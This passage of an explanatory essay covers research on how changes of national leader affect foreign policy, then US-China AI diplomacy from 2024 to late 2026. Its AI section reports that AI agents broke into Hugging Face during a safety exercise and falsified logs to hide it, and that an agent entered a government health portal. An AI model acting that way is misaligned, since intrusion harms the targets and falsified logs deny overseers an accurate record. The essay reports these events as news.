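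The most likely explanation is that by 1969 Mao had reason to fear a Soviet attack, and a hawk who fears one enemy may well reconcile with another. Goldfien says that his theory is only probabilistic and that other factors, such as the balance of power, also matter, so one exception does not refute it. But the case suggests that a leader's type matters less when the outside threat is strong enough.

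Goldfien chose two very different cases. Egypt and Israel were neighbours fighting over land, while the superpowers were far apart and had no major territorial dispute. Sadat ruled more or less alone, whereas Gorbachev had to deal with a Politburo. If a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove made peace in both cases, the differences between the cases can't explain why. But Egypt and the Soviet Union were also both in economic trouble, and both had much to gain from better relations with the West. We can't tell from the comparison whether they made peace for those reasons or because doves were in charge.

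A more basic problem is that both cases are successes. Suppose democratic hawks have faced autocratic doves in 20 rivalries and made peace in 2, while other combinations of leaders have made peace in 8 rivalries out of 80. The success rate would be 10 percent either way, so the type of leader would make no difference. Someone who looked only at the first two successes could not discover this. Goldfien acknowledges the limitation and suggests that researchers examine every rivalry between states. Some datasets list several dozen rivalries and others more than a hundred, and researchers would first have to decide which leaders were hawks.

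## What statistical studies find about leader turnover and foreign policy

Statistical studies avoid the problem of looking only at successes by examining what followed every change of leader over several decades, including the many times when nothing happened. Major arms treaties are too rare for this method, so researchers count more frequent events, such as votes at the United Nations, broken alliances, arms orders and military disputes.

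### How researchers classify a new leader

When George H. W. Bush succeeded Ronald Reagan in 1989, he drew on mostly the same groups that had put Reagan in office. Bill Clinton, who succeeded Bush in 1993, came to office with the support of different groups. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) introduced CHISOLS, a dataset that distinguishes between these two kinds of transition. According to *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (McCaig, 2016), it covered 2,412 leaders between 1919 and 2008, in all 169 countries with more than 500,000 people.

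QoG, a Swedish research institute that redistributes the data, gives the definition of a change in supporting coalition in *Number of SOLS changes in the year*. The coalition has changed if the groups whose support lets a new leader keep and use power differ from those that did so for the predecessor. QoG's yearly count ignores coalitions that last 30 days or less. QoG now lists data up to 2018.

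The researchers cannot directly observe who supports each of 2,412 leaders, so they use simpler signs that a leader's supporting coalition has changed, which *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025) summarises. In a democracy, the coalition changes when a leader from another party takes over. In an autocracy, it changes when one ruling clique or regime replaces another. A prince who succeeds his father does not count, nor does a general who succeeds a colleague in the same junta. By this standard, about half of all new leaders bring a new coalition. Coalition changes are more common in democracies, but autocracies often have them too, even without a coup or a new constitution.

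Some well-known successions would come out like this:

| New leader | New coalition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Malenkov and his colleagues, 1953 | No | The Communist Party stayed in power |
| Nixon, 1969 | Yes | A Republican replaced a Democrat |
| Sadat, 1970 | No | Nasser's regime stayed in power |
| Gorbachev, 1985 | No | The Communist Party stayed in power |
| Obama, 2009 | Yes | A Democrat replaced a Republican |
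| Turnbull, 2015 | No | The same parties governed Australia |

The rule is easy to apply to thousands of leaders, but it doesn't capture differences within a ruling party. Gorbachev is therefore classed as continuity, although he brought in advisers whose ideas his three predecessors had ignored.

### Alliances, sanctions and trade

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) uses alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001 to test whether frequent changes of leader make democracies less reliable partners. Nondemocracies were more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end date after a new coalition took power, but in democracies a new coalition made no difference. Democracies change coalitions more often, so their alliances would be less reliable than those of nondemocracies if each change had the same effect.

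By contrast, a 2004 study by Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that regular changes of leader made democracies less reliable allies. Both results may be right, because a government can leave an alliance in force and still fail to help when its ally goes to war.

Leeds and Mattes later extended the comparison to four areas of policy, using leadership changes from 1918 to 2018. When a new coalition took over, democracies kept to their existing policies on alliances, UN votes and economic sanctions more consistently than nondemocracies did. In trade, however, a new coalition made change more likely in both democracies and nondemocracies. One possible reason is that tariffs directly help or hurt more voters than alliances do. They benefit some industries and regions at the expense of others, and these often support different parties.

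Even in trade, democracies look steadier than autocracies by some measures. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) studied disputes at the World Trade Organization, where governments complain about one another's trade barriers. They found that a change of leader greatly raised the risk of a dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may have lowered the risk.

These are averages, and the United States may have moved away from them since the data end. In Rice University's *New Rice book*, Leeds says that Brexit and Donald Trump's policy changes may prove to be exceptions, though she and Mattes also discuss whether political polarisation could make democracies less consistent. Since 2018 the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice and rejoined it once, each time after a change of party in the White House.

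### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly votes on dozens of resolutions a year, which gives researchers a regular voting record for nearly every country. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015), in *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, found that countries change how they vote when a new coalition takes power, especially if they are not democracies. A government can change its votes without leaving any treaty, so the steadiness of democracies can't come only from the difficulty of breaking legal commitments.

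Alastair Smith's *Leader Turnover, Institutions, and Voting at the UN General Assembly* finds that after a new leader takes over, a country tends to move towards a neutral position between supporting and opposing the United States, particularly in a nondemocracy where a small group keeps the leader in power. A new leader may therefore bring an opponent closer to the United States, but may also move a friendly country away from it.

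Chance alone would produce part of this. A scale of alignment might run from −10 for a country that always opposes Washington to +10 for one that always supports it. If an autocrat at −9 dies, the next leader will probably be nearer to zero, because few leaders are that hostile. The successor of an autocrat at +9 will probably be less friendly for the same reason. A rival hoping for an opening should therefore expect more from the departure of an unusually hostile leader than from turnover in general.

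*International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations General Assembly* (DiLorenzo and Rooney, 2020) examined whether a new coalition matters less where outside pressure is strong, as structural explanations predict. It considered three pressures: a country's security environment, its economic dependence on others, and socialisation, meaning the habits and expectations it acquires from dealing with other states. According to ODU, the Virginia university where DiLorenzo worked, the study found that changes of leader had consistent effects across a wide range of international conditions.

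This is hard for the structural view to explain, but UN votes are easy for leaders to change. Most General Assembly resolutions bind nobody, so a new government can vote differently without giving up a missile or closing a coal mine. Dreher and Jensen, in *Country or leader?*, studied votes from 1985 to 2008 and found that new leaders gave the United States more support on important votes, but not reliably on the rest. They conclude that the new leaders were most likely hoping for material gain. A change of votes may therefore be an attempt to win American favour, and it doesn't show that the new leader would accept demanding limits on weapons or emissions.

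### Bringing troops home and buying arms

Sending or withdrawing soldiers is a more serious step than casting a vote. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covered all the coalition operations of those years and found that countries with a new leader were more likely to leave early. Two later cases fit this pattern. After Spanish prime minister José María Aznar's party lost the election of March 2004, his successor, José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero, brought 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq in less than two months. François Hollande won the French presidency in May 2012 and had withdrawn France's combat troops from Afghanistan by November, about two years ahead of plan.

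Researchers give three reasons why a new leader may be more likely to end a war. New leaders may want something different, they may judge the same reports from the front more harshly because they have no earlier decision to defend, and they have made fewer promises to allies and supporters at home. Other studies the researchers review support the last two reasons. Sarah Croco found that leaders who were in office when a war began tend to keep fighting when it goes badly, since voters would punish them for losing. Elizabeth Stanley and John Sawyer found that wars between states from 1816 to 2006 were more likely to end after a change of leader, as the Korean War did after Stalin died.

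Spain and France are democracies, so these withdrawals fit poorly with the claim that democracies keep their commitments. Perhaps this is because a president or prime minister can simply order troops home, whereas leaving an alliance involves parliaments and ministries. The timing of elections may also matter. A study of countries that sent troops to Iraq found that turnover alone did not make withdrawal more likely between 2003 and 2006, but countries were more likely to leave in months when they held elections.

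Mehrl found that a change of leader seems to have very little effect on a country's arms purchases from its existing suppliers. He had expected these purchases to fall, because suppliers could no longer be sure how the buyer would use the weapons. Myanmar seemed to fit this expectation in part. Russia and China kept supplying it after its army seized power in 2021, but records since the coup show no weapons from Israel, the Netherlands, South Korea or Vietnam, which had all supplied it before.

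He counted orders for major weapons from 1950 to 2022, because deliveries can come many years later and may only fulfill a previous leader's deal. For each buyer and year, he looked at countries that had sold it weapons in a recent five-year period. For Myanmar in 2022, that meant 11 of a possible 188. He then compared how often a supplier received an order in the year after a change of leader with how often it did in other years.

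A change of leader had no statistically significant effect in any of Mehrl's main models. A change of coalition reduced the chance of an order by about 1.5 percentage points, but only in the most elaborate model. The estimate is fairly precise, since even the far end of its margin of error is less than 3 points. Mehrl repeated the analysis for each country's biggest suppliers, for autocracies, and for autocracies where one person holds most of the power. He still found no consistent effect, even though theory and most earlier studies suggest that new leaders matter most in such autocracies.

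Mehrl suggests that suppliers may continue selling after a change of leader to keep their influence over the new one. If so, his result doesn't show that new leaders want the same policies as their predecessors, because other governments may be working to stop them from changing course.

### When a new leader makes conflict more likely

A rival doesn't know how far a new leader will go to avoid backing down. Suppose Belmark is considering a demand on Arvia's new president. If she is weak, she will give in and Belmark will gain 10, but if she is tough, there will be a crisis and Belmark will lose 8. Belmark thinks there is a 60 percent chance that she is weak, so its expected gain is 6 minus 3.2, or 2.8, and it makes the demand. Three years later, after watching her stand firm in other disputes, Belmark puts the chance at 30 percent. It would now expect to lose 2.6, so it doesn't make the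 demand.

The president can work this out too. If she gives in to the first demand, Belmark will learn that she is weak and make more, so even a weak president has reason to bluff at the start. Belmark may then refuse to believe her, and both countries may end up in a fight that neither wanted. The political scientists Cathy Wu, Amanda Licht and Scott Wolford call this the "turnover trap". Binghamton University's *Turnover test* describes their study of disputes between rival countries from 1918 to 2007, which found that the risk depended on how the new leader had come to power:

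| | Successor from the same party or regime | Successor from a different party or regime |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Disputes less likely to escalate | Disputes more likely to escalate |
| Autocracy | Disputes more likely to escalate | Disputes less likely to escalate |

In a democracy, rivals can assume that a president from the same party will behave much like the last one. A president from the other party is less familiar and will probably be in office for years, so rivals have more reason to find out what he will do. In an autocracy, someone who has just seized power is often busy with enemies at home and may not last, so rivals have less reason to test him. An heir to a secure regime has more freedom to act abroad, and rivals know it. The researchers' examples include Bashar al-Assad, who inherited power in Syria from his father in 2000. They also cite the threats that Trump and Kim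 Jong Un exchanged in 2017, when Trump had just taken the presidency from the Democrats and Kim had inherited power in North Korea.

The risk falls as each side learns about the other. By this classification, Gorbachev was an heir to a secure regime, one of the more dangerous kinds of new leader, yet his first two years brought summits with Washington and no military crisis. A leader's early term can also bring attempts at peaceful settlement as well as tests of resolve. Giacomo Chiozza and Ajin Choi found that newly elected leaders were more likely than established ones to use peaceful methods to settle territorial disputes.

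The prospect of a new leader can affect foreign policy before anyone takes office. Leeds told Rice University that a country can't deter or pressure its adversaries if they believe they can "just wait until the next leader comes". Waiting can also delay agreements, as it did with the arms talks when Nixon replaced Johnson. But as Robert Schub argues in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace*, waiting can prevent wars too, because a government that expects a less hostile leader on the other side has less reason to fight now.

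### Why these comparisons are not experiments

Researchers can't assign real leaders to countries at random, as they can assign survey respondents to read about a hawk or a dove. A government may fall because a war is going badly, which would give any government a reason to pull out.

Suppose 100 countries are in costly military operations and 100 are in cheap ones, and governments fall in 50 of the first group and 10 of the second. Suppose also that 60 percent of the countries in costly operations withdraw and 10 percent of those in cheap ones do, whoever is in charge. Then 31 of the 60 countries with new leaders withdraw, or 52 percent, compared with 39 of the 140 with old leaders, or 28 percent. New leaders seem to almost double the chance of withdrawal, although they have no effect on it.

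Pilster and colleagues tried to deal with this by matching, which means comparing countries that changed leaders with similar countries that did not. In the example, comparing costly operations only with other costly ones would show a withdrawal rate of 60 percent under both old and new leaders, and the false effect would disappear. But researchers can match only on what they have measured. If the data omit voters' disgust with a war, researchers may still credit the new leader with the effects of that disgust.

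Mehrl compared each buyer and supplier with the same two countries in other years, so lasting features of the relationship, such as distance or a common language, can't explain the result. He also allowed for changes that affected the whole arms trade, such as the end of the Cold War. But changes in a country's own circumstances can still both bring down its leader and alter its policy.

### What happens when an assassin misses

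Gunmen shot both Ronald Reagan and Anwar Sadat in 1981, and only Reagan survived. People may be more likely to attack a leader in bad times, but whether a bullet hits the heart is mostly luck. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used this luck in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) to get closer to an experiment.

"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War," a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, examines 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker fired a gun, set off a bomb or used another weapon, and 59 leaders died. Conditions before the attacks were similar in countries where the leader died and countries where the leader survived, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the death.

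After the death of an autocrat, a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. The effect on war depended on how much fighting there already was. A leader's death made small conflicts more intense, while there were some signs that it helped to end the most intense ones. Jones and Olken found little evidence that assassinations started new wars, despite the famous case of 1914. (The victim then, Archduke Franz Ferdinand, was the heir to a throne and not yet a ruler, so he would not be in their data.)

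The method solves much of the selection problem, but it measures an unusual kind of turnover. An assassination can cause anger and a struggle over the succession, as well as bringing in someone with different aims. A president's election defeat may have quite different effects. Few leaders died during a war, so the results on war are less certain than the one on democracy. Jones and Olken did not study treaties.

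### How far the results apply to arms and climate agreements

Most studies of cooperation start with existing commitments. Researchers can see whether an alliance or a military operation survives a new leader, but a possible treaty that nobody signed leaves no record. Suppose new leaders break 10 of 100 existing agreements and make 15 that their predecessors would have refused. A study that follows only the existing agreements will count the 10 broken ones and miss the 15 new ones, so turnover will appear to damage cooperation even though the total number of agreements has risen by five.

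The study closest to arms and climate treaties has a similar limitation. *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover* (Böhmelt 2019) used data on treaties among many countries since the end of the Cold War, and found that a country was less likely to ratify a treaty after a leader with a new supporting coalition took over. But it looked at cases where the previous leader had probably supported the treaty, so a new leader could do little to improve its chances. The finding fits George W. Bush's rejection of Kyoto after Clinton had signed it. The study doesn't measure how often a new leader ratifies a treaty the last one refused, as Kevin Rudd did with Kyoto in Australia.

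Studies of rivalry are better suited to finding openings because they examine when bad relationships end. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) reports that a rivalry is much more likely to end when a new supporting coalition takes over in one of the rival states. Changes in the system of government, such as a move from dictatorship to democracy, have a separate effect. But rivalries often last for decades, so the chance of one ending in any given year is small. Even if a new coalition raised that chance from 2 percent to 6 percent, the rivalry would still have a 94 percent chance of continuing that year. Rivals can also sign important agreements while their rivalry continues, as Washington and Moscow did in 1972.

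For American presidents, the finding that democracies are steady applies best to commitments with support in both parties. Most of the alliances that the United States has kept since 1949 had such support when the Senate approved them, but the Paris Agreement never did. The results for autocracies are harder to use because changes of coalition seem to matter most there, and neither the Soviet successions of 1953 and 1985 nor Xi Jinping's arrival in 2012 would count as one. The studies therefore offer little guidance on what a new leader might do in a state where one party stays in power. The United States made most of its arms agreements, and its climate deal of 2014, with such states.

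## The United States and China on AI under Biden, Trump and Xi

The United States and China make most of the world's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had their officials discuss the dangers of AI in 2024. Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, at first dropped most of Biden's AI policy. But in September 2026 he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither country had changed its leader since Trump's return, so something else must explain this opening. It is also very new and may come to nothing.

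### What Biden and Xi left behind

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in California in November 2023. The only round held before Biden left office took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about how China was using AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

The restrictions were a serious obstacle because Biden was asking China to cooperate on making AI safe while trying to keep China behind in developing it. In October 2022 he had barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. Developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of such chips, so Beijing saw the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and that was partly their purpose.

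On 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the election, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar promises in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. Neither country gave up much by agreeing, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. The commitment is also impossible to verify, since neither country will let the other examine how it would order a launch.

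### What changed under Trump, and what didn't

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office. The order had required companies training the largest models to tell the government about their work and share the results of safety tests. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

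In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In it, the administration promised to remove regulations that slowed companies down and to counter Chinese influence in international bodies that set rules for AI. It also told officials to test advanced models for threats to national security, so Trump had not abandoned safety testing altogether.

These changes came quickly because they required no vote in Congress. Export controls changed less. Trump kept Biden's basic policy of denying China the best chips, though he allowed Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, to sell China its H200 under licence. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Biden had let China buy.

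Trump has tightened the rules elsewhere. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

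### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first such dialogue under Trump.

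Several incidents that summer involved AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* says this happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health data.

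Some heads of AI companies then called for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Trump rejected the idea of guardrails, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

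Less than two weeks later, on 25 September, the White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, with the next exchange due in November. It also says the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

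The announcement left out most of the details a channel would need to work. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology publication, notes that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each government would have to tell the other.

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. No Chinese company signed it, and it is separate from the agreement with Xi, which came four days earlier.

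### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an interviewer that they had agreed humans must take part in any military decision that uses AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

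This goes well beyond the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put it in writing. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that AI must always remain under human control but does not mention the armed forces.

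| Date | Understanding | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview |

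Even a written version of the Shenzhen understanding would leave much unsettled. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can make decisions faster than its enemies. Commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends unless someone has settled which decisions people must make. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets, for example, takes part in the decision but has little control over it. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, similarly argued in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) that complicated systems fail in ways their operators cannot foresee, so promises of human control offer much less safety than they seem to.

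The dialogue did not meet in Shenzhen. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that he wanted the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Similarly, Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

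### What an incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use the channel would be that an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to websites in either country. He thinks both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

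The Hugging Face incident shows why company reports would come first. According to OpenAI's August report, the attack ended on 13 July, but the company did not work out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, the US government could have spent a week denying an attack that an American company had caused.

Trump weakened the American side of such a system when he revoked Biden's reporting rules, although those rules covered training and tests, not accidents. The accord of 29 September can't replace a legal duty to report. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. State senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media account, for its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that California could go first while Washington moved slowly. The article's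 state media origin is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat, but its questions about the channel are sensible. The article says the two governments should settle how quickly they must report an incident and what happens if one of them doesn't.

The two countries have had trouble with hotlines before. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would be just as useless if officials stopped answering when relations were bad, which is when they would need it most.

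### Why the opening came with the same leaders in office

Trade bargaining probably explains the timing best. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, who also negotiate over tariffs, led the talks. In Geneva two years earlier, the delegations came from the White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry.

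Each government had learned how much the other could hurt it. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. According to the White House, China agreed at a meeting in South Korea in October 2025 to lift its limits on exporting them. In September 2026 the two sides also agreed on lower tariffs for 30 billion dollars' worth of goods in each direction. They extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Both wanted to keep meeting, and AI talks gave them something to announce without lowering another tariff. The AI talks may therefore be among the first things dropped if the truce breaks down.

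But trade does not explain why they chose AI. The attack on Hugging Face in July can't be the reason for the dialogue, which the leaders had agreed to in May, but it may well be a reason for the channel. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic news site, reports that when Bessent described the planned channel before the September summit, he named two dangers: agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by groups outside government. The first matches what happened in the July attack.

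Pressure from AI companies came later still. Officials had been planning the September talks for at least seven weeks when Amodei published his essay, and Trump dismissed the idea of guardrails within days. The companies probably had more influence on the accord, which they signed themselves. According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race after China signed partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. That conference also came too late to explain what Trump agreed to in May.

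Personal diplomacy helped, at least by giving officials deadlines. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and planned to meet again in Miami in December. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". When reporters asked about tougher chip limits, he said he did not want to insult China just before arriving, but his officials announced a new limit the same day. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. As Treasury secretary, Bessent is therefore responsible for part of the policy that makes Beijing suspicious of the AI safety talks he leads.

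When a leader changes course in office, it is usually a sign that conditions have changed, but Trump has not changed course very far. He agreed to talk, which he had never ruled out, but has accepted no limit on American AI. At the summit in Shenzhen he spoke against "any form of globalist regulation". That week he also said that both he and Xi wanted regulations, and the day after the meeting he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). It is hard to know which of these remarks, if any, describes his policy.

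If Kamala Harris had won in 2024, which would have required a swing of less than a percentage point in three states, she would have inherited the Geneva talks and probably kept Biden's reporting rules. But she would also have kept his chip controls, and Beijing had not been eager for a second round of talks. A similar channel still seems likely under Harris once AI agents had started breaking into other people's computers, but she might have found it harder to defend at home, since Trump, like Nixon when he went to Beijing, is difficult to accuse of being soft on China. Even so, Trump's supporters would not accept every concession. Writing for the Heritage Foundation two weeks before the September summit, Harding (2026, *Xi Comes to Washington*) advised judging the meeting partly by whether Trump preserved American strategic leverage.

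### What researchers take from the Cold War

Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, and the political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023, six weeks before Kissinger died. They thought the United States and China should soon start the kind of talks on AI that Washington and Moscow eventually held on nuclear weapons. But they expected AI to be harder to control because private companies develop it, it is digital and so easy to copy, and it changes too fast for long negotiations.

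The closest precedent for the incident channel is an agreement that Washington and Moscow made in September 1971, eight months before SALT I. They promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They also promised to give warning if their radars detected unidentified objects or if something interfered with their warning systems. The agreement limited no weapons and required little trust, because each country wanted to know when an explosion was an accident. Washington and Beijing have the same interest in AI accidents. But the 1971 agreement specified which events counted, and the two countries' own armed forces held the weapons.

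Limits on AI development would need verification. Inspectors can't count AI models as they counted missiles, since a model is a file that anyone with access can copy, but they could count chips. The large data centres that train leading models use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that with enough preparation the problems would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Governments would need ways to check chips without exposing company secrets. Baker also thinks they should set up a partial inspection system early, so that they could expand it quickly if they later wanted a treaty.

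In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit describes how inspection might work. Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the records.

Suppose Arvia has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for banned training. If inspectors from Belmark check 300 declared chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so they would catch Arvia about 95 percent of the time. If Arvia's engineers found a way to train the same model with 250 chips, the same inspection would catch them only 53 percent of the time, and the inspectors would need to check about 1,200 chips to get back to 95 percent. The sample would not include any chips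 that Arvia never declared.

This example shows why rapid progress makes arms control difficult. Engineers improved nuclear missiles to carry more warheads, but a limit on silos covered the same thing in 1980 as it had in 1972. A limit on chips weakens somewhat each year as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. Rapid progress also makes it hard to choose what to limit. The officials who met in Geneva in May 2024 could hardly have written a rule about hundreds of agents breaking into a company together. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate and still did not limit multiple warheads.

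Private ownership may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants, and companies have accepted this. INF inspectors, who lived outside missile factories, had another advantage, because the missiles had no civilian use. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike and the technology is already in use throughout the economy. Inspectors then see too much that is secret and still can't tell what the technology is for. AI fits that description about as well as any technology does.

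Other researchers think deterrence could restrain countries where treaties can't. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect that a country close to building an overwhelmingly powerful AI would face sabotage by its rivals. That threat might make it hold back, as fear of retaliation held back the nuclear powers. But a government can see a missile launch, while it may only be able to guess how close a rival is to building such an AI. If it guessed wrong and attacked a data centre, it could start a war. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more worried. VOA reports that in an essay on 22 November 2026 he said it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are.

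### The climate comparison

In *The AI Power Paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman (2023) draw on both climate policy and arms control. They propose an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and separate arrangements to prevent an arms race between the United States and China. The climate panel gave negotiators a shared set of facts, although such a panel can't make governments act. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

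The Paris method of letting each country make its own pledges might also suit AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim for now is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Washington and Beijing could each announce rules for their own companies, as Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in 2014. This would not require inspections or the US Senate's approval.

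Each government has a selfish reason to prevent AI accidents even if the other does nothing, which is encouraging. A country that stops its AI agents from escaping protects its own hospitals and power stations first, whereas the benefit of cutting emissions is shared with the whole world. But many people in Washington and Beijing believe, more or less, that the country with the best AI will dominate the others, and climate negotiators had no such belief about the country with the highest emissions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel discussion that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. He thought the two governments might not be able to achieve much more than the modest results of September.

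### The changes of leader to come

The first political change will be in Congress, which the Democrats will control from January 2027. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but Trump could veto any such law. A narrower bill requiring companies to report incidents might have a better chance, and it would provide part of what Triolo says the channel needs.

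The Chinese Communist Party is due to hold its next congress in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. He has led the party since 2012, and in 2018 he had the term limit on the presidency removed from the constitution. He has no obvious successor, and most observers expect him to stay. If he did retire, a successor from the same party might still change policy towards Washington, as Gorbachev did.

The United States will elect a new president on 7 November 2028, who will take office on 20 January 2029, because the constitution bars Trump from a third term. Beijing must therefore decide whether to make an agreement with Trump or wait for his successor. Gorbachev faced the same choice with Reagan. Trump can win Republican support for an agreement more easily than a Democrat could, but his successor could easily drop any agreement he makes without Congress. And if AI keeps improving as fast as it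 has since the Geneva talks, an agreement on the systems of 2026 may be of little use by 2029, even if the new president wants to keep it.
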